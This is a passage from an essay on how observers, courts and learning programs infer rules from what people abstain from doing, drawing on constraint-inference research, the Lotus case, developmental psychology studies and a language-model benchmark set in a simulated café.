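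Observing more varied tasks mainly reduces the tendency to forbid everything unseen, because fewer harmless acts remain that nobody has done. For example, somebody making toast may never open the cupboard under the sink, and a program might infer that it is off limits. The program can avoid this mistake if it also observes somebody washing the dishes, who will open the cupboard to get the soap.

Kim and colleagues also work out when several tasks would identify the constraint exactly, apart from its scale. This requires as many different experts as there are combinations of state and action, so a five-by-five grid with four possible moves from each square would require 100. Each expert's task must offer more reward for breaking the constraint than for obeying it, and no expert's behaviour may be a mixture of the others'.

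They call this condition strong and think exact recovery of the constraint is the wrong aim for realistic problems. For a single task, they instead prove that their method can produce an agent that earns at least as much reward as the expert and, after enough rounds of training, breaks the true constraint only slightly more than the expert does. That is enough for building a safe robot, but it doesn't establish what the rule is.

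Varying the task also does little to separate a rule from a general dislike, since a friend who hates the sound of breaking china will be careful with the plates whatever you ask her to do. Observing different people is more useful, because their tastes usually vary more than the rules of the house. Suppose one person in five hates breaking plates enough never to risk it. If one guest is always careful, the evidence favours a rule over personal taste by at most five to one, even after a hundred visits. The ratio rises to nearly ten million to one if ten unrelated guests are all careful.

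This calculation assumes that the guests' tastes are independent, which is often false within a single culture. Hardly anybody in Britain eats horse, although it is legal. Asking another thousand British people what they eat would not show whether they are following a social rule or just grew up finding horse meat disgusting. Comparing them with people who moved to Britain from countries where horse is an ordinary meat would be more informative.

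Yue and colleagues describe studies from 2021 and 2022 in which researchers used a related approach to infer a reward from several experts who shared it but whose actions had sufficiently different effects. To identify a rule, one would instead look for people who want different things but are subject to the same rule.

Observers usually do not know exactly what those people want, and the method of Lindner and others does not require them to. It treats only blends of demonstrated behaviour as safe. This works for limits on average cost because the cost of a blend is the average of its parts. If one expert's behaviour costs 0.4 and another's costs 0.9, following each half the time costs 0.65, which must be within any limit that both experts respect. But the method cannot identify why the experts avoided everything else, and it would treat a shared dislike the same way as a rule.

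More recent theoretical work covers when an engineer can safely reuse a constraint without knowing it exactly. Yue and colleagues prove that a learned ban will leave an agent close to the best permitted behaviour in a new setting if actions have similar effects there and the ban already works well with the new rewards. They assume that the true constraint has not changed and that the agent has some chance of visiting every permitted state. They also assume that a constraint exists, so their results can help an engineer transfer a rule but not establish that there is one.

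### Rules that people may break at a price

So far a rule has meant an absolute ban, but many real rules allow exceptions when enough is at stake. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, ask whether a driver should break the speed limit in an emergency. They infer soft constraints, each with a penalty that reflects how serious a breach is. The agent tries to keep the total penalty low but may accept a penalty to reach its goal.

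In Glazier and colleagues' test grids, a breach reduces the agent's reward by 50 and an ordinary step reduces it by 4. Ignoring the chance that a move goes wrong, an agent would take twelve extra steps (a loss of 48) to avoid a breach, but not thirteen (a loss of 52). If no detour in the demonstrations adds more than twelve steps, this agent will look as though it is obeying an absolute ban. Glazier and colleagues define a soft constraint as an amount subtracted from the reward, which makes it mathematically the same as a dislike.

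Another kind of soft constraint limits how often something may happen, and it differs from a dislike even in principle. Suppose a delivery driver may park on the pavement on at most one trip in ten. Parking there saves two minutes in the suburbs and five in the city. If the limit applies separately in each area, a driver who wants to save time will use the full allowance in both.

By contrast, a driver with a fixed dislike of parking on the pavement worth three minutes would never do it in the suburbs and always do it in the city. A dislike could explain her doing it on one trip in ten only if she were exactly indifferent, which would require it to be worth two minutes in the suburbs and five in the city, so no single dislike fits both. Kim and colleagues allow for this by scaling the learned constraint differently for each task, and they say this is why pooling the demonstrations and inferring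 one reward is not enough.

Soft constraints, which allow some breaches, are also harder to transfer to new settings. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that a cost inferred from such a constraint no longer guarantees safety there, though they still expect it to work better than a fixed penalty when rewards change.

### Raising the stakes

The obvious test is to make the act more attractive and see whether people still reject it, as the nuclear surveys did. Suppose builders lock the library's roof and lengthen both paths round the building, so each path now has a reward of −16. A visitor who dislikes the courtyard by 10 would cross it about 96 times in 100, so a single visitor who still walks round favours a ban over that dislike by about 28 to one. Before the building work, ten visitors gave us almost no evidence either way.

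However, a visitor who dislikes the courtyard by 20 would still almost always walk round. Abstention shows only that any dislike behind it outweighs the largest gain the person has turned down. Suppose a dislike is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 100. Abstaining when the act would bring a gain of 50 then favours an absolute rule over a dislike by two to one, and abstaining when the gain is 90 favours it by ten to one. If the same person refuses 90 again, this adds nothing, because it rules out only the dislikes that the first refusal already ruled out.

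Some aversions are so strong that no test an observer could arrange would overcome them. A person who is terrified of flying may miss a well-paid job, a wedding and a funeral without believing that anything forbids getting on a plane. Changing the person's goal will not help the observer distinguish the fear from a rule either, since the fear applies to every flight.

The test can also miss a real rule, because most rules have exceptions. If half the people who accept a rule would break it for a gain of 90, seeing somebody break it for that gain favours a dislike over a rule by only 1.8 to one. The most useful stakes are therefore high enough to overcome most dislikes but too low to create an emergency.

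### Reasons that a rule excludes

Joseph Raz's account of rules suggests a better test. He held that a rule is partly an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In one of his examples, an officer orders a soldier to take a tradesman's van. A friend gives the soldier good reasons to refuse. The soldier admits the friend may be right, but thinks it isn't for him to decide, because an order is an order. He thinks he should not act on his friend's reasons at all, so he doesn't weigh them against the order.

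An exclusionary reason need not exclude every other reason. Raz also describes a man who has promised his wife to make decisions about their son's education only in the son's interests. Sending the son to an expensive school would prevent the man from leaving his job to write a book. Because of the promise, he must ignore the book when choosing a school, however much he wants to write it, but he may still consider whether the school has good teachers.

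An observer can look at which kinds of gain change a person's behaviour, as well as how large the gains are. Any kind of gain should overcome a dislike if it is large enough, whereas a rule should make people insensitive to some kinds of gain but still responsive to others. Suppose a driver is waiting at a red light on an empty road. If she merely dislikes driving through red lights, a large enough bribe should persuade her to do it. If she accepts the rule, she might refuse the bribe but move forward to let an ambulance pass.

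She might care more about the ambulance's patient than about the money, so her behaviour would not prove Raz right. The observer would need to know how she weighs the two when no rule is involved. If she normally wouldn't give up that much money to help a stranger, her choice at the light is harder to explain by those weights alone. Most constraint inference programs cannot make this comparison, because they add all gains into a single reward. A hard constraint in such a program excludes every gain the reward measures, which makes it a rather crude version of Raz's idea.

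It is also difficult to distinguish a rule that excludes only some opposing reasons from one that is just a strong reason to be weighed against them. A soldier who obeys an order to take the van but refuses an order to shoot prisoners may think that orders never exclude the reasons against murder. He may instead have weighed everything and found murder worse than disobedience. Both accounts fit his behaviour, so an observer would have to ask him or listen to how he defends himself.

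Permission provides a cleaner comparison, because it can remove a rule without making the act more pleasant. Many Catholics do not eat meat on Fridays in Lent. When St Patrick's Day fell on one of those Fridays in 2017 and 2023, many American bishops gave people permission to eat meat. Someone who had been abstaining because of the rule could then eat corned beef, while a vegetarian would still refuse it. Continued abstention proves little, because a Catholic might decline the permission out of devotion. But someone who eats meat that day and abstains again the next Friday was probably not abstaining out of distaste.

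Governments and officials sometimes reveal this difference by asking for permission. Admiral Sampson asked Washington for authority to detain Spanish fishermen, and the Federal Trade Commission asked Congress for wider powers. Neither would have needed to ask if only dislike had held them back. But someone who obeys only from fear of punishment would also ask, and would also act once permission removed the danger. Such behaviour can therefore show that an outside restriction held someone back, but not whether they accepted it as a rule.

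## What may be concluded about acts nobody was seen to do

A Catholic who eats corned beef one Friday and refuses it the next has faced the choice on both days, but most possible acts never come up while anyone is watching. If we see someone walk through four rooms of a museum, we can't tell from her route alone whether she could also have entered a fifth. What we can infer depends on how we came to see those four rooms. If we still have no evidence about the fifth, we have to decide whether to treat it as open or closed.

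### How the examples were chosen

Suppose the museum has ten rooms, five downstairs and five upstairs, and we wonder whether the upstairs is closed to the public. We find photographs of four visitors, each of whom picked an open room at random, and all four are downstairs. This would happen one time in 16 if every room was open, and every time if only the downstairs was open, so the photographs favour closure by 16 to one.

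Now suppose a friend picks four rooms at random from the floor plan and asks a guard whether each is open. All four happen to be downstairs, and all are open. This time the four open rooms are no evidence about the upstairs, because our friend was just as likely to pick them whether or not the upstairs was closed. Psychologists call it strong sampling when examples come only from what is allowed, and weak sampling when somebody picks them without regard to what is allowed.

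Programs that infer constraints usually assume strong sampling, because they model a demonstrator who chooses only among permitted paths. This assumption is reasonable for an expert who knows and follows the rules.

The way the examples were collected may also have left some acts out. If the museum's only camera is downstairs, every photograph will show a downstairs room, whatever the rules are. France relied in *Lotus* on the scarcity of reported prosecutions, but law reports may not have covered every trial. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* draws on the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's idea of epistemic coverage. Roughly, a source gives you coverage of a subject if most facts about that subject would have reached you through it. If a source lacks coverage, the absence of a report is only weak evidence that nothing happened.

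People seem to take some account of how informative an absence is. Anne Hsu's *When something is missing* gives the example of somebody who drinks only light beer. Each drink fits the generalisation that he drinks beer, so an observer never sees a contradiction and has to notice that dark beer is missing. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (Hsu, Horng and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments in which participants judged whether an absence was a coincidence or part of a pattern. The researchers varied how far people should have expected the absence. The participants' judgements were consistent with a simple Bayesian model, in which an absence means more the less probable it would be by chance.

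That is encouraging for anyone who relies on ordinary judgement about abstentions, though the experiments concerned whether something never happens, not why.

### What a teacher leaves out

If a museum guide lists the rooms you may visit and leaves out the map room, you will probably conclude that it is closed. Suppose the guide forgets an open room one time in 20. The omission then favours closure by 20 to one. A passer-by who mentions a couple of rooms he liked might leave out any particular open room four times in five, so his omission of the map room favours closure by only 1.25 to one. If you began with even odds, you would be 95 percent sure that the room was closed after listening to the guide, and 56 percent sure after listening to the passer-by.

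In *The double-edged sword of pedagogy* (2011), Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues tested whether young children reason like this. They built a toy with four hidden functions: a tube that squeaked, a light, a pad that played notes, and a mirror. A helpful teacher who knew about all four should show them all, since a child who saw only one would get a false idea of the toy. A child who trusts the teacher and is shown only one function can therefore infer that the toy has no others.

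The researchers tested 85 preschoolers at a science museum. For one group, the experimenter announced that she would show how her toy worked, and made it squeak. She gave a second group the same lesson but broke off right after it, saying she had forgotten to write something down. With a third group, she pretended that she had just found the toy and had made it squeak by accident. The last group saw no demonstration. She then invited every child to play with the toy and figure out how it worked. The table gives the averages.

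| What the child saw | Seconds of play | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found, out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete lesson | 119 | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| Interrupted lesson | 180 | 5.30 | 1.30 |
| Apparent accident | 133 | 5.90 | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 | 6.15 | 1.15 |

The most useful comparison is with the children whose lesson was interrupted. They had the same friendly adult and saw the same demonstration, but the interruption explained why she showed them nothing more. They explored almost as widely as the children who had seen no lesson.

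A second experiment, with 64 preschoolers, varied whom the adult was teaching. Of the toy's three other functions, children who were taught directly found an average of 0.50, and those who overheard a lesson given to another child found 0.75. Children who overheard a lesson given to their own parent found 1.31, and those who heard the adult remark to herself that she liked making her toy squeak found 1.00. Bonawitz and colleagues' explanation is that a teacher chooses examples to suit what her pupil already knows, so a child can learn from what she leaves out for another child but not from what she leaves out for an adult. They concede that the children may have paid less attention to a lesson given to their parent, though the children learned to work the squeaker equally well in both cases.

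A later study, *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, found that teaching led preschoolers to try fewer things only when it included a demonstration. This fits the same explanation, because an adult who encourages a child without choosing what to show has not left anything out.

None of this establishes that the children inferred a rule. They may have thought that the toy did nothing else, that squeaking was the best thing it did, or that pulling the tube was the proper way to play with it. Only the last would be a belief about a norm, and it is the least likely because the children were invited to explore.

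Children also hold omissions against a teacher. *Order Matters* (Gweon and Asaba, 2018) describes a 2014 study by Hyowon Gweon and three colleagues. Six- and seven-year-olds watched a puppet teacher show one function of a toy to a pupil who knew nothing about it. For some children, the toy had only that function, and for others it had three more. The children rated the teacher lower when the toy had the extra functions, though the demonstration was identical. In another experiment, six-year-olds explored a new toy more widely if its teacher had left things out before.

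Gweon and Asaba then had children rate both kinds of teacher. The 28 six- and seven-year-olds told the two apart whichever they saw first, but the 82 four- and five-year-olds did so only if they saw the fully informative teacher first. The younger children apparently needed to see a complete lesson first to recognize that the other teacher's lesson was incomplete.

A government that abstains from an act is seldom trying to teach anyone. A navy that leaves fishing boats alone is more like the adult who enjoyed making her toy squeak, so what it doesn't do is weak evidence of a rule. Somebody who records demonstrations for a robot is much closer to a teacher and may take care to show everything the robot will need. Most of the programs described earlier don't use this difference, because they model an expert who is trying to do the task well, not to inform the learner. They would treat a carefully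 planned lesson the same as a recording of ordinary work.

### The *Lotus* presumption

When the evidence about an act is inconclusive, lawyers need a default. In *Lotus*, France said Turkey had to point to a rule entitling it to prosecute Lieutenant Demons. Turkey said it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. The court agreed with Turkey and held that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed".

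The judges adopted the opposite default for acts on another state's territory. A state may not exercise its power there unless a rule permits it. Turkey could try Demons once he had sailed to Constantinople, but its police could not have gone to Marseille to arrest him.

Serdy (2026) defends the *Lotus* judgment. He distinguishes the broad *Lotus* principle, that international law permits whatever it does not prohibit, from the narrower rule that both flag states have jurisdiction when their ships collide. He thinks many critics attack propositions the majority never endorsed. According to *Might Contain Traces of Lotus*, scholars shunned the judgment for decades but have lately become more sympathetic to it.

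Supporters of the presumption of freedom argue that states have no legislature above them and make law mainly by agreeing to it, so a court that presumed prohibitions would bind them to rules they had never accepted. Critics of the presumption reply that states now depend on one another so much that one state's freedom often restricts another's. This was already true in 1927, when Turkey's freedom to prosecute a French officer meant that France did not have the sole right to try him. The presumption doesn't determine whose freedom should prevail in such a conflict.

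Critics also object to treating the absence of a prohibition as approval. After Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in 2008, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court whether the declaration was in accordance with international law. The court answered in 2010 that it did not violate international law, after finding that general international law contained no applicable prohibition of such declarations. *Does Kosovo Lie in the Lotus-Land of Freedom?* (2011) accepts the result but finds the method not fully satisfactory. Among other steps, it examines the court's treatment of "in accordance with the law" as equivalent to "not prohibited".

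Legal theorists call an act weakly permitted if no rule forbids it, and strongly permitted if a rule allows it. *Les coordonnées juridiques du principe du Lotus* (Kolb, 2025) discusses this distinction and the problem of deciding when the law contains no prohibition. An observer who has found no sign of a ban can claim at most a weak permission. States may never have considered the act, and they remain free to ban it once they do.

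The same default helped to decide the nuclear weapons case. The International Court found no rule that specifically authorised the weapons, and none that made a weapon's legality depend on authorisation. It said that states make weapons illegal by prohibiting them. On that view, an ambiguous record of non-use could not establish a ban. Had the court required a permission instead, the same ambiguity would have counted against the nuclear powers.

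### Learners who know only a few rules

Ordinary people have to fill similar gaps when they learn a few rules and then meet a case that none of the rules covers. They might assume that anything not forbidden is allowed, which philosophers call the principle of natural liberty, or that anything not allowed is forbidden, which they call residual prohibition. In *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, the philosophers Gaus and Nichols report experiments in which people who learned prohibitions tended to infer natural liberty, while those who learned permissions tended to infer residual prohibition.

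Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, repeated one of these experiments with 80 adults. They described a farm with red, blue, yellow and green barns, where the mice had a rule book. Half the participants read that mice were allowed to visit the red and yellow barns, and the other half read that mice must not visit them. Everyone then rated how permissible it was for a mouse to visit the green barn, on a scale from 1 to 6. The average rating was 1.93 after the permissions and 5.74 after the prohibitions.

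These answers follow from the reasoning about teachers. Someone who wants to explain the rules briefly will list the exceptions, so a list of prohibitions suggests that most things are allowed. If the green barn had also been out of bounds, a helpful teacher would have said so.

But Stegall and colleagues had told the participants that the rule book contained only two rules, which left much less to infer than in real life, where nobody gets a complete list. The participants also read explicit rules instead of watching anyone obey them. When we watch mice enter some barns and pass others by, it isn't obvious whether we should treat this as a list of permissions or of prohibitions. If the experiments are a guide, two observers of the same mice could reach opposite conclusions about the green barn because one had noted which barns the mice entered and the other which they avoided.

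Nichols and Gaus found that people who learned one rule of each kind still tended to think a new act was allowed, but less so if the act could do harm. The result was less clear for rules about duties. When Stegall and colleagues told another 40 adults that mice *must* visit the red and yellow barns, the average rating for visiting the green one was 4.02, which was not reliably different from the middle of the scale.

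They also put the question to 103 children aged four to six. Of those who heard that two barns were "not okay", 25 out of 35 said Marky could enter the green barn, and older children were more likely to say so. Of those who heard that mice had to visit two barns, 23 out of 33 said Marky could not enter another. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026) reports results for 115 adults and 120 children, and found that children who learned prohibitions remained restrictive about new acts until the age of five. Young children may therefore start from something like residual prohibition and only later infer that anything not on a list of prohibitions is allowed.

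### Unvisited places as unlabelled data

A program that learns from demonstrations has examples of what is allowed but usually none of what is forbidden. If it treats everything the demonstrators did not do as forbidden, it assumes residual prohibition without justification. Positive-unlabelled learning, a branch of machine learning, avoids this assumption. It trains a program to sort cases into two classes using labelled examples of only one class and a mixture of unlabelled cases.

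*Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) introduced positive-unlabelled learning to constraint inference. Its program first learns to tell demonstrated states from unlabelled ones, then adjusts the boundary between them because some unlabelled states are also permitted. Many positive-unlabelled methods assume that the labelled examples are a fair sample of everything in their class. In *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Peng and Billard (2024) rightly consider this unrealistic for demonstrations, since an expert who takes the shortest permitted route visits few of the permitted states.

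Their program starts by treating every state in the demonstrations as allowed. Like Chou and colleagues, they then look for runs that earn more reward than the demonstrations, here with a simulated robot. The program labels a state in those runs forbidden if its distance from the nearest demonstrated states exceeds a threshold. It then trains a neural network on these labels and the demonstrations to classify every state. The robot looks for better runs under the new constraints, and the cycle repeats.

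With the threshold at zero, nearly everything the demonstrators did not visit counts as forbidden, and raising it reduces what is forbidden. Peng and Billard admit that choosing the threshold can be tricky. For a simulated running robot with an 18-dimensional state, they assumed that about 80 percent of the states an unrestricted robot visited were forbidden, and set the threshold to match. They did not derive that figure from the data, and a lower one would have led them to infer fewer prohibitions.

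In one test, a robot arm had to reach a target without hitting tall cylinders, and a program inferred the forbidden positions from ten demonstrations. On average, it identified 94.2 percent of the forbidden positions, but only 47.6 percent of the positions it marked as forbidden were actually forbidden. For every 100 forbidden positions, it wrongly marked about 104 allowed ones. The robot broke the real constraint in about 0.5 percent of its steps. With a different way of steering the arm, the program identified 99.9 percent of the forbidden positions, but only 42.1 percent of the positions it marked were actually forbidden.

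The program did better on a speed limit that stood for a user's preference. The robot was allowed to move at up to 0.58 metres per second in each direction, but the imagined user wanted it to move more slowly in two of them, especially up and down. After 30 demonstrations, a robot trained by the new method exceeded the limits in 3.5 percent of its steps, compared with 28.1 percent for the method of Anwar and colleagues.

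### Needless caution and unwitting breach

Whether 104 needless restrictions are a fair price for missing only six real ones depends on what each mistake costs. Let q be the probability that an act is forbidden, B the cost of doing it if it is, and L the loss from abstaining if it is not. Abstaining is then the better choice when

q > L / (L + B)

If brushing against a glass is 50 times as bad as taking a detour, a robot should avoid any spot with more than about a 2 percent chance of being forbidden. If a guard would merely ask the museum visitor to leave the map room, and missing the room would be nine times as bad, she should stay out only if she is at least 90 percent sure that it is closed. The guide's omission should therefore keep her out, because it makes her 95 percent sure, but the passer-by's should not, because it makes her only 56 percent sure.

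Residual prohibition is therefore defensible where a breach could do serious and irreversible harm, particularly to others, and where the agent can easily ask permission. It suits a surgical robot or a guest in a laboratory full of unlabelled bottles. Natural liberty makes more sense where the rule-makers have had a fair chance to announce their rules and where mistakes are easy to correct. Most of daily life meets these conditions, and a person who waited for permission for everything would get little done.

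The formula leaves out what an agent learns from acting. If a newcomer breaks a rule, somebody may tell her, but if she wrongly believes that a room is closed, she may never find out that it is open. This is how the children who had a complete lesson lost their chance to discover the light and the music. Needless caution can therefore last much longer than an unwitting breach, which is a reason to lean towards treating an act as permitted when the possible harm is small.

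One reason to accept the *Lotus* presumption in ordinary disputes is that if judges wrongly leave states free to act, the states can agree on a prohibition afterwards. Many did so in 1958, when they adopted a convention that limited prosecutions after collisions at sea. The presumption is much harder to defend for nuclear weapons, because no treaty could undo even one use of them. A court may still decline to announce a ban that states have not accepted, but that is no reason for a government to think that using the weapons is safe or right.

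### How far an inferred rule extends

An observer who correctly infers a rule may still be wrong about its scope. Suppose no state has ever prosecuted a serving foreign minister of another country. This abstention is consistent with a rule protecting foreign ministers, a rule protecting all ministers, and a rule protecting foreign ministers until 2040.

The philosopher Saul Kripke generalised this problem in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. He imagined someone who has never added a number as large as 57. All her answers so far fit both addition and an invented operation, "quus", which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Kripke argued that nothing in her past behaviour, or even in her past thoughts, establishes which of the two she meant.

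Some of these alternatives are easier to deal with than others. Suppose a park has as many skateboarders as cyclists, and a warden rebukes three people, all cyclists. If the rule covered both groups, all three would be cyclists only one time in eight, so the rebukes favour a rule against bicycles alone over a rule against both by eight to one. People seem to reason this way. Stegall and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Partington, Nichols and Kushnir in which adults inferred from a handful of breaches whether a rule applied broadly or narrowly, and children did the same by the age of seven.

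No such calculation can exclude a rule that lapses in 2040, because until then conduct would be exactly the same as under a permanent rule. We dismiss it because we assume that rules rarely have arbitrary expiry dates, which we didn't learn from these abstentions. Kripke's answer, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, was to look beyond the individual to the community. We may say that someone is adding as long as her answers agree with those other people would give. For the ministers, this means waiting to see how governments respond when someone prosecutes a minister of trade.

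## How well people and language models infer rules from others' conduct

A visitor to a foreign town has to work out the local rules in an afternoon by watching a few strangers, whereas lawyers may have to wait decades for a government to prosecute another country's minister of trade. People infer local rules quickly and fairly sensibly, although they tend to mistake what is common for what is required. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do it less well. In tests published in November 2026, they learned rules mostly from being punished themselves, and the strongest of them also inferred many rules that did not exist.

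### Trays and litter

Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, studied whether people treat norms and desires as separate causes of behaviour. They told 200 Americans two short stories. In one, Bailey finishes a restaurant meal and leaves the tray instead of returning it. In the other, Avery is walking along a city street and drops some crumpled paper instead of holding on to it. In each story, someone sees this and can object or keep quiet.

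Some participants estimated how likely it was that a norm existed, what the characters wanted, and what they would do under each combination of norm and desire. Tan and Ong put these estimates into several models and used Bayes' rule to calculate what an observer should infer from each action. They compared the results with the inferences that a separate group of participants made. In the fullest model, a norm influences people both directly and by changing what they want. Two simpler models included only norms or only desires.

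For the litter story, the full model's predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.934, where 1 is a perfect match. The model with desires alone reached 0.772 and the one with norms alone 0.461. People therefore seem to consider both desires and norms when they explain why somebody did or did not drop litter. The tray story is inconclusive, because the desires-only model and the full model both scored 0.944. Tan and Ong suggest that the models' results differ more when the norm is a ban, because a ban tends to conflict with what people want.

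The judgements changed much as one would expect from Hart's account of criticism. Participants became less confident that there was a norm against littering when Avery dropped the paper, and more confident again when the onlooker asked Avery to pick it up.

The experiment is less informative about abstention. Many participants were certain that littering was against the rules before Avery did anything, so they could hardly become surer when Avery held on to the paper. If an abstention is twice as likely when a rule exists, it should make someone who was 50 percent sure of the rule 67 percent sure, which is easy to detect in a survey, but someone who was 95 percent sure only 97 percent sure. Participants also read the proposed norm in the question and only had to judge how likely it was, whereas a visitor to a foreign town would first have to think of it.

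### Groups that nobody knows

Tan and Ong recommended repeating the experiment in a more alien setting, where participants would have no idea what the norms were. Duan, Guo and colleagues came close to this in *A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms* (2026), using animations of a group of five moving cartoon characters. Before seeing how the characters moved, participants put the chance of a given norm at about 50 percent. The more characters they saw moving in a straight line, the more confident they became that the group had a norm of doing so.

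In another experiment, some of the characters deviated. When only a quarter of them moved in a straight line, participants thought there was probably no norm. When half did, participants' estimates of the probability of a norm stayed about where they had started, and when three quarters did, the estimates were well above 50 percent. Unlike some of the programs described earlier, participants evidently did not treat one breach as proof that there was no rule.

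But a simple count of conforming characters would produce much the same pattern. Duan and colleagues compared their Bayesian model with one that only tracked frequency, and found that both predicted people's answers, though the Bayesian model captured finer differences. They varied how many characters conformed but not how much each gave up by conforming, so their results do not show whether people give more weight to abstentions that require giving up more. They concluded from a third experiment that people can infer a norm without first inferring what the group's members want. If so, people may well infer a rule even when a shared taste would explain the behaviour equally well.

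*Rethinking Norm Psychology* reviews studies in which children and adults confuse what is common with what is allowed or required. In one, researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that listening to a certain kind of music was common in a group. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and explained this with phrases such as "that's not allowed". Taste in music is clearly a matter of preference, and the children had been told only that most of the group shared it.

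People are better at taking into account how many different individuals are involved. In *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences*, participants read stories about imaginary cities in which either one person did something often or many people each did it rarely. They judged the behaviour more acceptable when many people did it. This is reasonable for the same reason that ten careful guests are better evidence of a house rule than one.

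Punishment doesn't remove all doubt about whether a regularity is a rule, because it too can be interpreted in more than one way. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, invented societies where, for example, an authority catches somebody "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of the offender's "jats". In their first study, 358 people rated how wrong the act was before and after learning what the authority did. On average, they thought an act was more wrong if the authority had punished it.

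How much punishment changed people's view of an act depended on what they already believed. Punishment changed their view a little over half as much when the story described the authority as not particularly concerned with justice as when it described the authority as just. The effect was even smaller if they had learned beforehand that the act was harmless, and they concluded instead that the authority was biased. Punishment is therefore good evidence of a rule only if the observer has some reason to trust the punisher. The simulated newcomer in the park, which learned a rule from four punishers in a hundred, did not adjust for whether they could be trusted.

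### A program that watches its neighbours

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built a program that learns rules from what others do, without any punishment. The agents live in a simulated orchard beside a river. They earn reward by eating apples, which grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Each agent has its own territory, and some are cleaners or farmers. One rule forbids taking apples from another agent's territory, and another requires cleaners to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30 percent dirty.

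The program starts with a list of 68 possible rules and gives each a low probability. For every rule, it calculates how attractive each available action would be to an agent that wanted apples but obeyed that rule. Like Scobee and Sastry's method, it assumes that agents usually but not always choose the more attractive action. A neighbour is more likely to pass up a ripe apple just across a boundary if a rule forbids taking it, so when a neighbour does this, the program raises the probability of that rule. If the neighbour takes the apple, the program lowers the probability. The program also assumes that the same rules apply to everybody, so it can combine evidence from all its neighbours.

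By watching three experienced agents who followed five rules, the program learned most of the rules within 300 steps. Methods that learn from sanctions by trial and error have needed millions of steps. The program did poorly on a farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples, giving that rule a probability of only about 40 percent. Farmers had to run after the cleaner to pay, and when they failed to do so, the program often treated this as evidence that they had no duty.

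The program's main weakness was accepting rules that weren't real. By the end, it had accepted 83 percent of the five real rules on average, but only 32 percent of the rules it accepted were real, or about four out of 13. Watching for longer helped it find more of the real rules but also led it to accept a larger share of false ones. A quarter of the way through, it had found only 25 percent of the real rules, but 47 percent of the rules it accepted were correct.

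Some of the false rules applied only to situations that never arose. For example, the program inferred that agents must not move when the river was more than 55 percent dirty. The river never became that dirty because the agents kept cleaning it, so no agent had a chance to break the rule. Oldenburg and Tan call this an accidentally fulfilled prohibition.

Other errors came from rules that overlap. To keep the calculation manageable, the program assesses each rule as if it were the only one. If the real rule requires cleaners to act when the river is 30 percent dirty, their cleaning also fits a rule that sets the limit at 40 percent. An observer already sure of the first rule would not need the second, but the program counts the same conduct as evidence for both, which is a version of the double counting that Wood warned lawyers about.

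Oldenburg and Tan also tested whether rules would survive as old agents died and new ones replaced them. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, because everybody obeyed it all the time and newcomers had plenty of examples. Duties specific to one role tended to disappear, even when agents lived for 600 steps. A newcomer could learn a cleaner's duties only from the one other cleaner, who might not have had to perform them while the newcomer was watching.

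In a further experiment, three learners started with no rules. Each tentatively followed rules it thought might exist, saw the others apparently doing the same, and became more confident. They ended up agreeing on several rules, many of which served no purpose. Their beliefs were false at first but became true because the learners acted on them. Wood accepted that a custom might begin in the same way. However, the experiment depended on learners designed to want to obey whatever rules they believed in, and governments are less willing to obey the rules they believe in.

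### Newcomers in a café

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a similar task, but without a list of rules to choose from. A model controls a newcomer in a simulated café, who has to do things such as take a seat and then leave. Six to ten agents are present, all subject to a rule that the newcomer does not know. When an agent breaks the rule, everyone sees a red cross appear on that agent. The 50 rules are arbitrary, so that a model cannot succeed by recalling ordinary manners. One forbids leaving by the bottom door, one allows movement only on even-numbered turns, and another requires the queue at the counter to bend to the left.

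The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the rule. At each step it writes down what it thinks the rule is and how confident it is. It then uses its final belief in a series of tests where the shortest route always breaks the rule. For example, if nobody may use the bottom door, the newcomer's seat is right beside that door. The tests create both the opportunity and the incentive to break the rule, which observers of real abstentions usually have to look for. A program that took the shortest route failed every time.

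The newcomer passes a test only if it finishes its task without breaking any rule. The table shows the percentage of tests passed in the café. Access rules govern where an agent may go, procedure rules govern how or when it may move, coordination rules govern how to queue, and allocation rules govern who may use which seat, door or area.

| Kind of rule | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | Best human |
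|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 69.4 | 69.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Procedure | 48.5 | 45.5 | 84.8 | 100.0 |
| Coordination | 66.7 | 20.8 | 91.7 | 88.0 |
| Allocation | 30.3 | 48.5 | 84.8 | 67.0 |
| All | 55.3 | 44.0 | 90.7 | 88.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol passed more than twice as many tests when the researchers told it the rule, so it mainly had trouble learning the rule, not following it. Both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did best on access rules, half of which simply forbid a zone, a door or some of the seats. They did nearly as well in buildings they had not seen, where Claude Opus 5 passed 51.3 percent of the tests and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 40.7 percent. The small open models in the study passed almost none.

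Fifty people each tried two of 25 rules, so each rule got about four attempts, and the table gives only the best human attempt at each. These figures show that people can solve the tests, but the average person might do considerably worse.

### What the models learned from

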